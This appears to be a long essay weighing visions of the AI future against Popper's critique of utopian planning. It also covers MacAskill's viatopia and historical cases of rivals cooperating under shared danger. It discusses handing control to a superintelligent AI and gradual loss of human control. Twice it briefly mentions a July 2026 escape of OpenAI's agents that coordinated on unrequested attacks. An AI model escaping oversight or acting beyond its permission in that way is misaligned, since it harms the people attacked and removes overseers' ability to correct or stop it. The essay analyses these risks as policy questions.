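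The economist Friedrich Hayek opposed central planning as firmly as Popper did, but wanted his own side to have a grand vision. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), he argued that intellectuals strongly influence public opinion in the long run. He wrote that politicians who had attempted only what seemed practicable had found that even this soon became impossible, because public opinion had moved and they had done nothing to guide it. He concluded that "what we lack is a liberal Utopia", a programme bold enough to go beyond what was politically possible at the time.

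Hayek's utopia can fit within Popper's concession because it was a vision of a free society, to be achieved by persuasion, in which people make their own plans. Hayek's advice also helps explain why someone might publish a proposal like Plan A while expecting governments to reject it.

### Four questions for an AI vision

Popper's arguments suggest four questions to ask about a vision of the AI future. The answers below cover Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Plan A, and the most extreme form of handover, in which a godlike AI arranges the world as it sees fit.

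| | Amodei's essay | Plan A | Full handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fix an end state? | Partly: democracies dominate permanently | Partly: superintelligence, with limited handover | It fixes who decides, but not what they decide |
| Does it need concentrated power? | Yes, in a coalition of democracies | Yes over chips, less so over AI models | Yes, almost without limit |
| Can people notice and undo errors? | Often in medicine, but perhaps not in the race | Mostly, until the handover | Only if the AI lets them |
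| Is there room for dissent? | Yes, inside the coalition | Yes, but not to build outside the deal | Only if the AI lets them |

### Amodei's cures and Amodei's coalition

Much of Amodei's essay passes the test fairly easily because it is about evils that Popper wanted governments to fight, such as disease and poverty. People don't need to share a theory of the good life to want a cure for Alzheimer's, and regulators can withdraw a new drug if it turns out to be dangerous.

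The proposed coalition of democracies, which Amodei hopes will stay dominant permanently, does worse by Popper's standard. Popper valued democracy because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed, so he would hardly have objected to a country that stayed democratic. But people outside the coalition could not vote it out, however badly it treated them. The coalition would also need military superiority, and if the rush to achieve it led to a loss of control over AI, an election couldn't fix that.

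The essay is still far from a blueprint. Amodei presents the triumph of democracy as a hope that may well fail, and by 2026 he had changed the proposal so that any country could join by meeting the coalition's standards. A government that had built an army and an alliance around the strategy would find it much harder to revise than an author would.

The speed of the change is a separate problem. Amodei imagines 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten. A study that followed patients for ten years would finish only as this "compressed 21st century" was ending, by which time doctors might have replaced the treatment several times. If work, government and family life changed at a similar pace, researchers would struggle to tell which change had caused what. Popper expected this confusion to come from planners who remade everything at once. Competing companies could cause it without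 any plan, so avoiding blueprints would not be enough to keep reform piecemeal.

### Plan A and the value of a detailed plan

Plan A specifies steps towards superintelligence more than a way of life, and its 2040 date could change. But those steps would transform society as much as many utopias would, since few Americans would still have paid jobs by the late 2030s.

The plan would concentrate power in some ways and spread it in others. Two governments would control nearly all new AI chips, which is why Hotz calls the plan a recipe for autocracy, but dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. Larsen and colleagues want to avoid a race partly because it could leave a tiny group in charge of "the world’s only army of superintelligences".

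Plan A does best on noticing errors. Companies would have to publish their research, so outsiders could find and report mistakes, and the two governments could stop raising the limit if something went wrong. It does less well on undoing them, because the computing power built up during the pause would speed up any new race. After 2040, AI systems would have the final say over the use of nuclear weapons, and people might be unable to take that power back.

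Another defence of the plan is that Larsen and colleagues wrote it down in detail. They say that doing so "opens us up to criticism", and they hope critics will compare their policy with the best existing plans rather than with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. This is close to what Popper wanted. He thought the secret of science was a readiness to learn from mistakes, and critics can find mistakes in a detailed plan far more easily than in a phrase like "radical abundance". Larsen and colleagues have also changed their minds after finding mistakes, as Kokotajlo did about domestic regulation.

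But a critic reading a scenario can only find certain kinds of mistake, such as a missing step or an actor who behaves implausibly. Popper thought that the knowledge needed to rebuild a society has to come from experience. He noted that a manufacturer would hardly put a new engine into production from even the greatest expert's drawing without first building a model and adjusting it. By that standard, the scenario is a good drawing that still needs a model. Governments could test parts of it by letting foreign inspectors into a few data centres, or by checking whether sales records reveal where the chips are. If inspectors missed half the chips in a trial, the plan's estimate of 98.5% would be wrong, and critics could not have discovered that by reading the scenario.

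Popper also warned that people become attached to a blueprint once they have made sacrifices for it. Kokotajlo risks only some embarrassment by admitting an error, but a president who had given up a lead over China for the deal would find it much harder to admit that the deal was failing. The authors' openness is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how governments would behave after ten years of following the plan.

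### Handover and the wisest ruler

Scott Alexander's version of full handover has no blueprint in the usual sense, because nobody knows beforehand what the AI will do. The handover would still be a permanent decision about who rules.

Popper thought that asking who should rule had misled political philosophers since Plato. People who ask this tend to answer "the wisest", as Plato did when he gave power to philosopher-kings. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper proposed asking instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He thought it sensible to hope for the best rulers while preparing for the worst. Full handover gives an AI the job of Plato's philosopher-king and leaves people with no way to dismiss it.

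Supporters of handover can make the serious reply that Popper's planners failed because they were human. They couldn't gather enough knowledge, didn't hear complaints and died before the work was finished. A superintelligent AI might listen to billions of people at once, predict the effects of a reform far better than any ministry, and keep working for centuries. If Popper's arguments depend on human limits, they may not apply to such an AI.

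This reply has some force against the arguments about knowledge and succession, but much less against the argument about aims. If science can't show which ultimate aim is right, neither can a system that is better at science. The AI would have to choose between people's ideals or find a compromise, and those who disliked the result would have no way to appeal. The Soviet chandeliers also suggest a problem that greater ability wouldn't solve, because the factories were doing well by the planners' measure and the measure was wrong. An AI that pursued a slightly wrong aim very competently might not detect any error to correct.

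Smaller handovers can be piecemeal. A city could let an AI control its traffic lights, compare accidents and journey times with the year before, and switch back if the results were worse. It could then try the same with ambulances. Popper's arguments don't count against this as long as the city keeps people who know how to run the system and have the authority to take it back.

According to the theory of gradual disempowerment, even this could go wrong. Each trial might succeed, and the city might sensibly dismiss its traffic engineers because it no longer needed them. After hundreds of such decisions, the city's people could lose the ability to govern it, even though no single trial had given them a reason to stop. A reformer who checks one institution at a time would also need to check how much control people still have overall.

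### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Piecemeal reform depends on mistakes being small. In the 1940 lecture, Popper said that a failed reform of a single institution does little harm and is fairly easy to fix. This is true of most changes to health insurance or schools. It may not be true of advanced AI, where one company could train one system and permanently lose control of it. Training that system would be a modest experiment by Popper's standards, since it would change a single product at a single company.

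Repeating such experiments increases the risk. Suppose that each new generation of AI has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster from which humanity can't recover. The chance of at least one such disaster is about 39% after 50 generations and about 63% after 100. Learning from mistakes can lower these figures only if smaller mistakes come first. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was one of these smaller mistakes, because people survived it, investigated it and could tighten their precautions. But a serious failure might happen without a milder one of the same kind before it.

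Popper knew that some mistakes could be final. In *Utopia and Violence*, first given as a talk in 1947, he wrote that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade of the war. He wanted international institutions that could tell aggression from defence and suppress aggression, and did not suggest learning to handle the weapons by trial and error. He thought countries could build these institutions without first agreeing on an ideal society.

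A similar approach to AI would mean preventing the experiments that people might not survive, and using trial and error for the rest. Governments could test inspection methods and safety rules on today's systems, where a mistake would still do fairly little harm. But they would have to set a limit on the most dangerous systems before seeing one fail, using theory, evidence from weaker systems, and scenarios of what might happen. That limit might be wrong, so they would also need a way to change it as they learned more.

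## Can a vision guide choices without fixing an end state?

A government that fights one evil at a time, as Popper advised, needs a way to set priorities, especially if several new dangers appear in the same year. William MacAskill thinks a vision can help set them without describing an ideal society. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that companies were heading for a world of humans and trillions of AI beings without any idea of how the two would live together. He said that he is a moral philosopher and has "no clue what that good society looks like."

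In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill therefore proposes aiming for a "viatopia" (meaning "by way of this place"), an intermediate stage from which society would be well placed to identify and reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. By "near-best" he means at least 90% as good as the best. He compares viatopia to an education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life, and to high ground, which lost travellers can head for to see where they are.

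One possible viatopia is the long reflection, an earlier proposal from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what the best society would be before making any permanent choice. MacAskill now thinks the debate might not take very long with help from superintelligent AI.

### Between utopia and protopia

Utopians choose an ideal end state and try to reach it. MacAskill objects that past utopias tend to look dystopian to later generations, and that ours probably would too. With advanced AI, a utopian might build a system that follows a single moral theory, such as maximising total happiness, and put it in charge of the world. If the theory were wrong, people might have no way to correct it.

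Protopia is the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for a society that improves steadily in small steps and has no ideal end state. MacAskill treats it as a newer name for Popper's piecemeal engineering, and says both rule out acting on any big picture of where society should go. Popper's own view was less strict, since he let reformers keep an ideal in mind. A piecemeal reformer could hope for viatopia and still test one change at a time.

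MacAskill mainly objects that protopia gives no way to set priorities when many large problems arrive at once. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would face decisions, many of them hard to reverse, about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, races to grab resources in space and the moral status of digital beings.

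To convey the pace, MacAskill asked listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to imagine the hundred years from 1925 compressed into ten. The atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima about three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, said that with 24 hours instead of 13 days the Americans would probably have acted more aggressively. This example supports slowing down at least as well as having a vision, because Kennedy and his colleagues needed time more than a vision of a good society.

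But governments also need a reason to slow down. MacAskill asks whether they should speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance, or slow it down while they invest in wisdom, security and coordination. He fears protopians would choose the quick gains. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, pointed out that an AI that might soon kill everyone is a near-term problem too. MacAskill replied that protopia gives people no way to say that one problem is much more important than another.

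That seems too harsh. A protopian can ask how likely each evil is and how many people it might hurt, much as a health ministry does. The two approaches differ more over losses that nobody would feel. Suppose AI made everyone healthy and comfortable under a world government that no one could ever change. Perhaps few citizens would complain, and a reformer looking for urgent evils might find none. A supporter of viatopia would object that humanity had lost its chance at something much better.

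### What a society needs whatever it wants

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
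- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help a society steer. The society should keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, let better arguments win out over time, and make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

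Rivals could probably accept this list more easily than a full description of the good life. But it doesn't settle whether to hurry or slow down, the choice MacAskill uses to argue for the list. Hurrying would bring abundance and technology sooner, while slowing down would reduce catastrophic risk. All three goals are on the list, and he doesn't say how much of one is worth giving up for another.

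David Mathers, commenting on Forethought's essay, noted that it leaves out the concentration of power and wealth. MacAskill discussed power in the later interview, and on this topic viatopia does lead to advice that people dispute. Some of those who worry most about extinction want a few actors, or even one, to control the most dangerous technology until the danger passes. MacAskill wants power widely spread, because he thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken values and that people who win supreme power tend to be worse than average. Such rulers also hear less criticism, so they are less likely to notice their errors.

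Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, in which people who disagree about policy settle on a way of deciding it. MacAskill liked the analogy and cited the American convention of 1787, where a few dozen delegates spent months agreeing on procedures that allowed later generations to debate and experiment. But a procedure can leave most questions open and still settle the one that matters most to people excluded from making it. Enslaved people had no delegates at the convention, which protected the import of enslaved people until 1808, even against a constitutional amendment.

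### At least half as good as the best

MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half the value of the best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of the society's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The best feasible outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile, roughly the best of 10,000 equally likely ways the future might go. An outcome includes a society's whole history, so people who care about fair processes can give a low score to a pleasant world that a dictator imposed.

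If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society needs an expected value of at least 50 to qualify. The societies in this table are invented.

| Society | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 60% chance of 95, 40% chance of 0 | 57 | Yes |
| Safe | Certain to get 45 | 45 | No |
| Coin toss | 50% chance of 100, 50% chance of 0 | 50 | Yes, just |
| Dark gamble | 60% chance of 95, 40% chance of −20 | 49 | No |

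If 0 means extinction, Gamble counts as a viatopia despite its 40% chance of extinction, while Safe, where survival is certain, does not. Yet MacAskill's own list of primary goods includes "very low levels of catastrophic risk", and many people would rather leave Safe to their grandchildren.

This happens because the definition is neutral about risk, so a 50% chance of 100 is as good as a certain 50. Suppose Gamble adopted safety measures that cut its chance of extinction from 40% to 10% but lowered the value of its good outcome from 95 to 60. Its expected value would fall from 57 to 54, so by this measure the precautions would be a small mistake.

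MacAskill could reply that Safe is certain to lose more than half of what the future might have been. How convincing this is depends on what life is like in a society that scores 45. MacAskill thinks the best futures are far better than ones that merely get rid of poverty, disease and tyranny, so Safe might be wonderful by present standards. Someone who thinks ending the obvious evils would achieve nearly all the value the future could have would score the same society at 90 or more. MacAskill calls this view "easy eutopia". He told 80,000 Hours that if it is correct, viatopia isn't very interesting, because humanity will probably get there anyway.

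Some philosophers think people can rank outcomes but can't measure how much better one is than another. For them, MacAskill offers an alternative definition, in which a viatopia has a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. None of the four societies would meet this definition. Gamble's 60% chance of success isn't very high, and Safe has no chance of a near-best outcome. The alternative fits the list of primary goods better because it rules out reckless bets. But two people could both campaign for viatopia with different definitions in mind and disagree about whether to risk extinction.

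No government could calculate these figures anyway, because the probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. MacAskill accepts that viatopia is a framework for organising thought and "not the most substantive thing". His policy advice in the same interview hardly depends on it. He opposed a halt to AI training now, partly because less scrupulous developers would catch up, but favoured slowing down once AI is speeding up AI research.

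Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* questions whether anyone can score futures at all. The essay criticises another of MacAskill's ideas, "saturationism", a theory in which an extra life adds less value the more it resembles lives that already exist. The institute argues that no theorist can work out the best future in advance, because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results. John Stuart Mill called these "experiments in living". Part of this criticism doesn't apply to viatopia, because it leaves the discovery to people who come later. But the criticism does apply to the formal definition, since "half as good as the best" means something only if somebody could in principle score both.

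### Do reformers need to know where the top is?

Viatopia also bears on an older philosophical dispute about whether reformers need a conception of the ideal society. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks they don't. Kamm explains in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen draws an analogy with paintings, since a person can judge a Picasso against a Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect painting would be.

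Sen also makes a stronger claim. In Valentini's summary, knowing the ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing societies. It isn't sufficient because a society can be closer to the ideal and still be worse. In one of Sen's examples, a person who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red.

In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture in memory of the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, Sen (2008) recalls that ul Haq fought poverty all his life but never theorised about justice. Sen considers ul Haq's arguments against South Asia's arms race as strong as ever. By the same reasoning, people could show, without first describing the best possible future, that a race to superintelligence is worse than a slowdown.

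In 2010 the philosopher A. John Simmons objected that comparing two societies isn't the same as choosing a route. Like the hiker in fog, a reformer can take a step up that leads away from the highest peak, or get stuck on a low hill, as in this row of six possible societies, each one reform away from its neighbours:

| Society | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How just it is | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

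A country that starts at A can improve by moving to B. Both of B's neighbours are worse, so a government that accepts only improvements will stay at B. To reach F, it has to pass through C and D, and it would have no reason to do so unless it believed that something better lay beyond them.

The transition to a more just society can also hurt the people who live through it. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a Crooked Timber blog post responding to Sen's 2009 book, points out that making a society more just in the long run may require sacrificing one generation for later ones. It argues that theories about such choices need a theory of the ideal.

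The political philosopher Gerald Gaus accepted that the landscape might look like this but doubted that anyone could see across it. Gaus (2018) describes the idealist as a climber "going down for a while before forging up the next slope". People can judge societies similar to their own fairly well, but their judgement becomes less reliable as societies become less familiar, and the ideal may be the least familiar of all. Gaus called the resulting dilemma "The Choice", which *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) describes as one between fairly certain local improvements and the pursuit of an uncertain ideal.

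Suppose that C, D and E each last for one generation and that F then lasts indefinitely. If F is certain to be worth 9, leaving B gives the country a higher total by the fourth generation, 4 + 2 + 6 + 9 = 21, compared with 20 for staying at 5. Now suppose that F has an even chance of being worth 9 or 3, and that nobody can leave it. Its average value is 6, so the expected total from leaving B only equals the total from staying after six generations. In either case, the second generation has to live at 2.

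According to Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Gaus's advice is probably to climb the mountain you are on, because you can't see the highest one from there. Will Wilkinson writes for the Niskanen Center that he once used the ideal of a stateless society as a guide to politics, but now thinks that even people who feel sure of their ideal are probably wrong about it. Carroll argues in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* that finding a path to the ideal is also harder than its defenders suggest.

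In the same landscape, MacAskill asks his lost travellers to find a place with a better view rather than walk towards a peak they can't see. In the row of societies, that place need not be the best one nearby. C might be a viatopia even though it scores only 4, if people there could see further, reform their institutions easily and turn back when they made a mistake. Here MacAskill agrees with Simmons that moving to a slightly worse society can be worthwhile.

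But Gaus's doubt applies to viatopia too, because someone has to predict which unfamiliar society would be good at choosing its direction. Mathers asked why anyone should be better at describing viatopia than utopia. MacAskill's comparison with a teenager is a weak answer, because parents know that education keeps options open from watching many other people grow up, and nobody has watched a society go through a transition to superintelligence. A better answer is that some of the primary goods, such as avoiding a nuclear war, would help in almost any future, but protopians already want those.

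### Letting people choose their own utopia

A society could also avoid choosing an end state by letting people choose separately. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" of many communities, each pursuing its own idea of the good life. People could leave any community, and no community could force its vision on the others. In Scott Alexander's similar Archipelago, like-minded people form communities on separate islands, and a central government keeps the peace and protects the right to leave. MacAskill thinks such frameworks could count as viatopias, and hopes people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time.

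Enforcing the right to leave would take more than a strong police force. Suppose one island teaches its children that life everywhere else is unbearable. They can legally leave when they grow up, but few will try. If the central government sends in teachers to correct the lesson, it interferes with how the community raises its children. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* gives religious education as an example of how hard it is to separate preventing domination from imposing values.

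In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) sorts the possible outcomes by how well communities preserve their cultures and how open their borders are to people and ideas.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Each community becomes a prison | Many cultures live side by side and learn from one another |
| **Weak cultures** | Every culture stagnates | One culture takes over |

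Only one of the four is what Nozick had in mind, and advanced AI could push communities away from it. Personalised propaganda could help one culture absorb the others, or a community that feared this might use AI to block every message from outside. Ramsahoye suggests that a government might eventually design citizens who have no wish to leave, in which case the right to leave would not protect them.

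This also conflicts with MacAskill's hope that the best societies will win. If one society attracted everybody, the world would have a single culture, which Ramsahoye counts as a loss even if that culture were good. Liberal pluralists could accept the result if people had chosen it freely. But the enforcer would then have to judge whether a billion people had moved because they liked the society or because an AI system had worked out how to persuade each of them.

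Simon, a commenter on Forethought's essay, proposed a more familiar framework, in which markets would shape the future while governments broke up monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Toby Ord replied that a market can be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, and still leave one person flourishing and eight billion in misery. Simon agreed that governments would also have to redistribute wealth. So even a framework that leaves people free to choose their own ends needs to specify how much wealth each person starts with.

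### Who decides when the thinking is over?

Keeping options open is difficult because safety may require permanent decisions. The long reflection can begin only once humanity is safe from catastrophe. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, achieving that safety would very likely require large, irreversible decisions about global government, settling space, enhancing human minds and deploying AI. People were supposed to use the reflection to consider those decisions before making them. For example, a world authority able to stop anyone from building dangerous AI would need inspectors everywhere and the power to overrule governments. If people decided against world government a century later, they might be unable to dissolve it.

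Supporters could choose measures that are easier to undo, such as a ten-year treaty that countries must vote to renew. That would leave more options open, but the protection would end if a vote failed. Supporters will have to give up some options either way, and the advice to keep options open doesn't help them decide which.

Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over. If a majority could end it, they would be tempted to do so while they were ahead. If everyone had to agree, one group could keep it going for ever, along with any temporary arrangements that suited them. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested never finishing, so that society would always treat its answers as provisional. That would remove the need for a final vote, but some choices, such as settling a distant galaxy, would be hard to reverse.

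People might not even agree on how to reflect. MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but Wei Dai, another commenter on Forethought's essay, points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A religious community might regard losing its faith as a failure of reflection, while a secular philosopher might call it a success. Wei Dai also thinks that people hold moral views partly to gain status and are reluctant to admit it. A newsletter reader objected to MacAskill's habit of writing "we", arguing that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, "we" would have had it by now.

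MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he puts more hope in compromise than in everyone coming to agree. Groups that value different things could trade so that each gets most of what it wants. This is harder when they compete for the same resources. Suppose two groups each want to fill the universe with happy lives but disagree about what happiness is. If they divide the universe equally, each gets half of what it wants. They could do better only by creating a hybrid kind of life that was more than 50% as good by both standards, and MacAskill guesses that there generally isn't one.

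His biggest worry about such trades is extortion. Once people are willing to pay to prevent things they hate, others can profit by threatening to do them. If animal lovers paid farmers to close cruel farms, someone could plan a crueller one to collect the money.

Tristan Katz objects to offering any positive vision of the transition. Katz argues that if the change could be as momentous as the evolution of life and happen within years, the priority is to delay it, and that a hopeful essay that doesn't say so might mislead people. MacAskill's essay mentions slowing down, but only as one side of a question. A company that wants to move quickly could quote his remarks about abundance and leave out the rest.

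In a reply to MacAskill, Charbel Raphael suggests combining local experiments with different ways of living, a budget for solving urgent problems one by one, and viatopia as a shared culture that motivates people without dictating where they end up. Charbel Raphael considers the shared culture the hard part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design, but cites the United Nations Charter as proof that countries can agree on a direction without becoming alike. The Charter's drafters also shared a danger, since they had lived through two world wars, and the first aim in its preamble is to save future generations from war.

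## Have rivals cooperated because of shared goals or shared dangers?

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it. They shared a danger and, in outline, a vision of a good future, with atomic power stations and no atomic bombs, but the talks that followed failed.

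A group of advisers to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had worked out the original American plan. They doubted that inspectors could prevent cheating if each country ran its own plants. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. The group wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, so that anyone else who had such a plant would obviously be cheating.

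Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June, added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

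Neither government objected to the future the other described, but they disagreed about who would be vulnerable on the way there. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to give up its monopoly before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and showed no sign of stopping it. The case counts equally against the idea that a shared vision produces cooperation and the idea that a shared danger does.

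### Abolishing every nuclear weapon, or one kind of missile

Forty years later, the leaders of the same two countries came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed the idea in Reykjavik in October 1986, and both said they were willing. But they disagreed about whether a world without nuclear weapons should include Reagan's planned missile shield. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the shield to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan thought the shield would make disarmament safe in case anyone cheated, while Gorbachev saw it as a way for the United States to attack first and survive the retaliation.

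Fourteen months later, they signed a much narrower treaty banning land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty didn't cover the missile shield, long-range weapons or the rivalry between communism and capitalism. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and watched missile factories for 13 years. A complete ban was also easier to check than a limit on numbers, because finding a single missile would prove a violation.

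An advocate of positive visions could reply that the larger vision helped produce the smaller treaty. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil and the removal of these missiles from Europe, and he might have conceded less at a meeting with less ambitious aims. That is plausible, although he also badly wanted to spend less on weapons. Even if it is true, the two leaders got their treaty only after Gorbachev stopped insisting on settling every issue together. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

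### A direction for Europe, and 17 goals for the world

The best historical case for a positive vision is the declaration that the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, made on 9 May 1950. He proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which other countries could join. He said the goal was a European federation and the danger was another war between France and Germany. But he said that Europe would be built through practical achievements that gave countries reasons to stick together, not all at once or according to "a single plan".

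Six countries signed a treaty the following year. The new authority could fine companies that broke the rules, and a court settled disputes. The treaty left open whether there would ever be a federation and what it would look like. Schuman's vision probably helped, because it let French politicians present a concession to a recent enemy as the start of something better. The countries also had more immediate reasons to join. France needed German coal, and West Germany wanted to escape the controls that the Allies had put on its industry.

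The same six governments then tried to integrate faster by signing a treaty to create a common European army, but in 1954 the French parliament refused to ratify it. Although the vision was the same as it had been four years earlier, an army raised much harder questions than coal did about who would give orders, and it offered France less in return.

The UN's Sustainable Development Goals are a purer test of a shared vision, because they came with almost no means of enforcement. In 2015, all 193 member states adopted 17 goals for 2030, including an end to extreme poverty and hunger. Governments choose their own policies and report on their own progress. In *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies. They found that the goals had mostly changed how governments and organisations talked,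 and had rarely led to new laws or budgets that could be traced to them.

The review covers only the first few years, and changes in language sometimes come before changes in law. Still, this vision is about as widely shared as any, and governments mostly did what they would have done without it.

### Where does the disaster begin?

Shared fear failed to produce cooperation in 1946, but it does under some conditions. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, looked for those conditions in an experiment with 400 students, in groups of ten, at a German computer laboratory. They had climate change in mind but didn't tell the students.

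Each student received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for a common pool. Ten chips cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Each of the ten students received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, no matter who had bought it. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, each student lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and made non-binding pledges of how much each would contribute.

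Each of the ten students went home with €32.50 if they all bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any. A student who bought none while the others bought 15 would save €6 but push the group below 150 chips, and would leave with €22.75. Cheating therefore left a student worse off as long as the others could be relied on, as in the assurance game between AI developers.

Other groups faced more uncertainty. For some, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. For others, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel chose the number after they had bought their chips. The remaining groups faced both kinds of uncertainty.

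When the students knew both the size of the loss and the number of chips needed to avoid it, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single student had broken a pledge. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, all ten groups avoided it. When the number of chips needed was uncertain, none of the 20 groups did. Students who didn't know how many chips they needed made proposals that were no less ambitious. When only that number was uncertain, they proposed a total of 166 chips on average but then bought 77. When they knew both figures, they proposed 152 and bought 151.

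This happens because, once the pool is between 100 and 200 chips, one more €1 chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer (1% of €15), plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. So the buyer spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the group as a whole gains €2. Uncertainty has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is only 145 to 155, each chip within it reduces the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to the buyer, who should buy it.

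By this reasoning, cooperation should break down when the range is wider than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports results for five ranges, with ten groups in each.

| Chips needed | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
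|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to end reliable cooperation, because keeping a promise was no longer in the students' interest. They hadn't become less honest or less afraid of losing €15.

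### What if nobody knows AI's danger point?

AI developers are much nearer the bottom of that table than the top. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before its developers lose control of it, and experts' guesses vary widely. A company that delays one model for three months can't tell whether it has prevented a catastrophe or made no difference. If the experiments are a guide, AI companies will endorse ambitious goals, promise somewhat less than those goals require, and do less than they promised.

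More encouragingly, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, so people may not have to settle whether an AI disaster would kill everyone or only do terrible damage in order to cooperate. But every student knew that there was a threshold and that crossing it would cost at least €10, while some of the people who decide how fast to build AI doubt that a threshold exists.

The model also shows how a positive vision could help. If each student had €30 to lose instead of €15, cooperation should survive a range of up to about 32 chips instead of 16. People who vividly picture a good future have more to lose in a catastrophe that would prevent it. But each student would need about €95 at stake, more than six times the original amount, to make cooperation worthwhile when the range runs from 100 to 200 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test these larger stakes. In AI, a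 brighter future can also raise the prize for winning alone, whereas no student in the experiment could win alone.

Better measurement might help more. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 participants play a similar ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. Some groups knew only that they would need to contribute between $0 and $240 in total. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that the required total was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the more precise warning increased cooperation, and even then many groups could not be sure of avoiding disaster.

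The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents gave developers good evidence that a swarm of agents could work together on attacks nobody had asked for, but it didn't show how much more capable such a swarm would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Research that narrowed this down would help companies coordinate, even if it didn't describe a good future.

An intermediate target may help too. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups had to reach one total by the middle of the game and another by the end. The extra target modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one. The series of capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would work similarly if companies agreed on where to set them.

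### How the ozone treaty made staying out costly

Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when people know where the danger begins, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Otherwise, they need to arrange a penalty themselves. Governments did this in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer from CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

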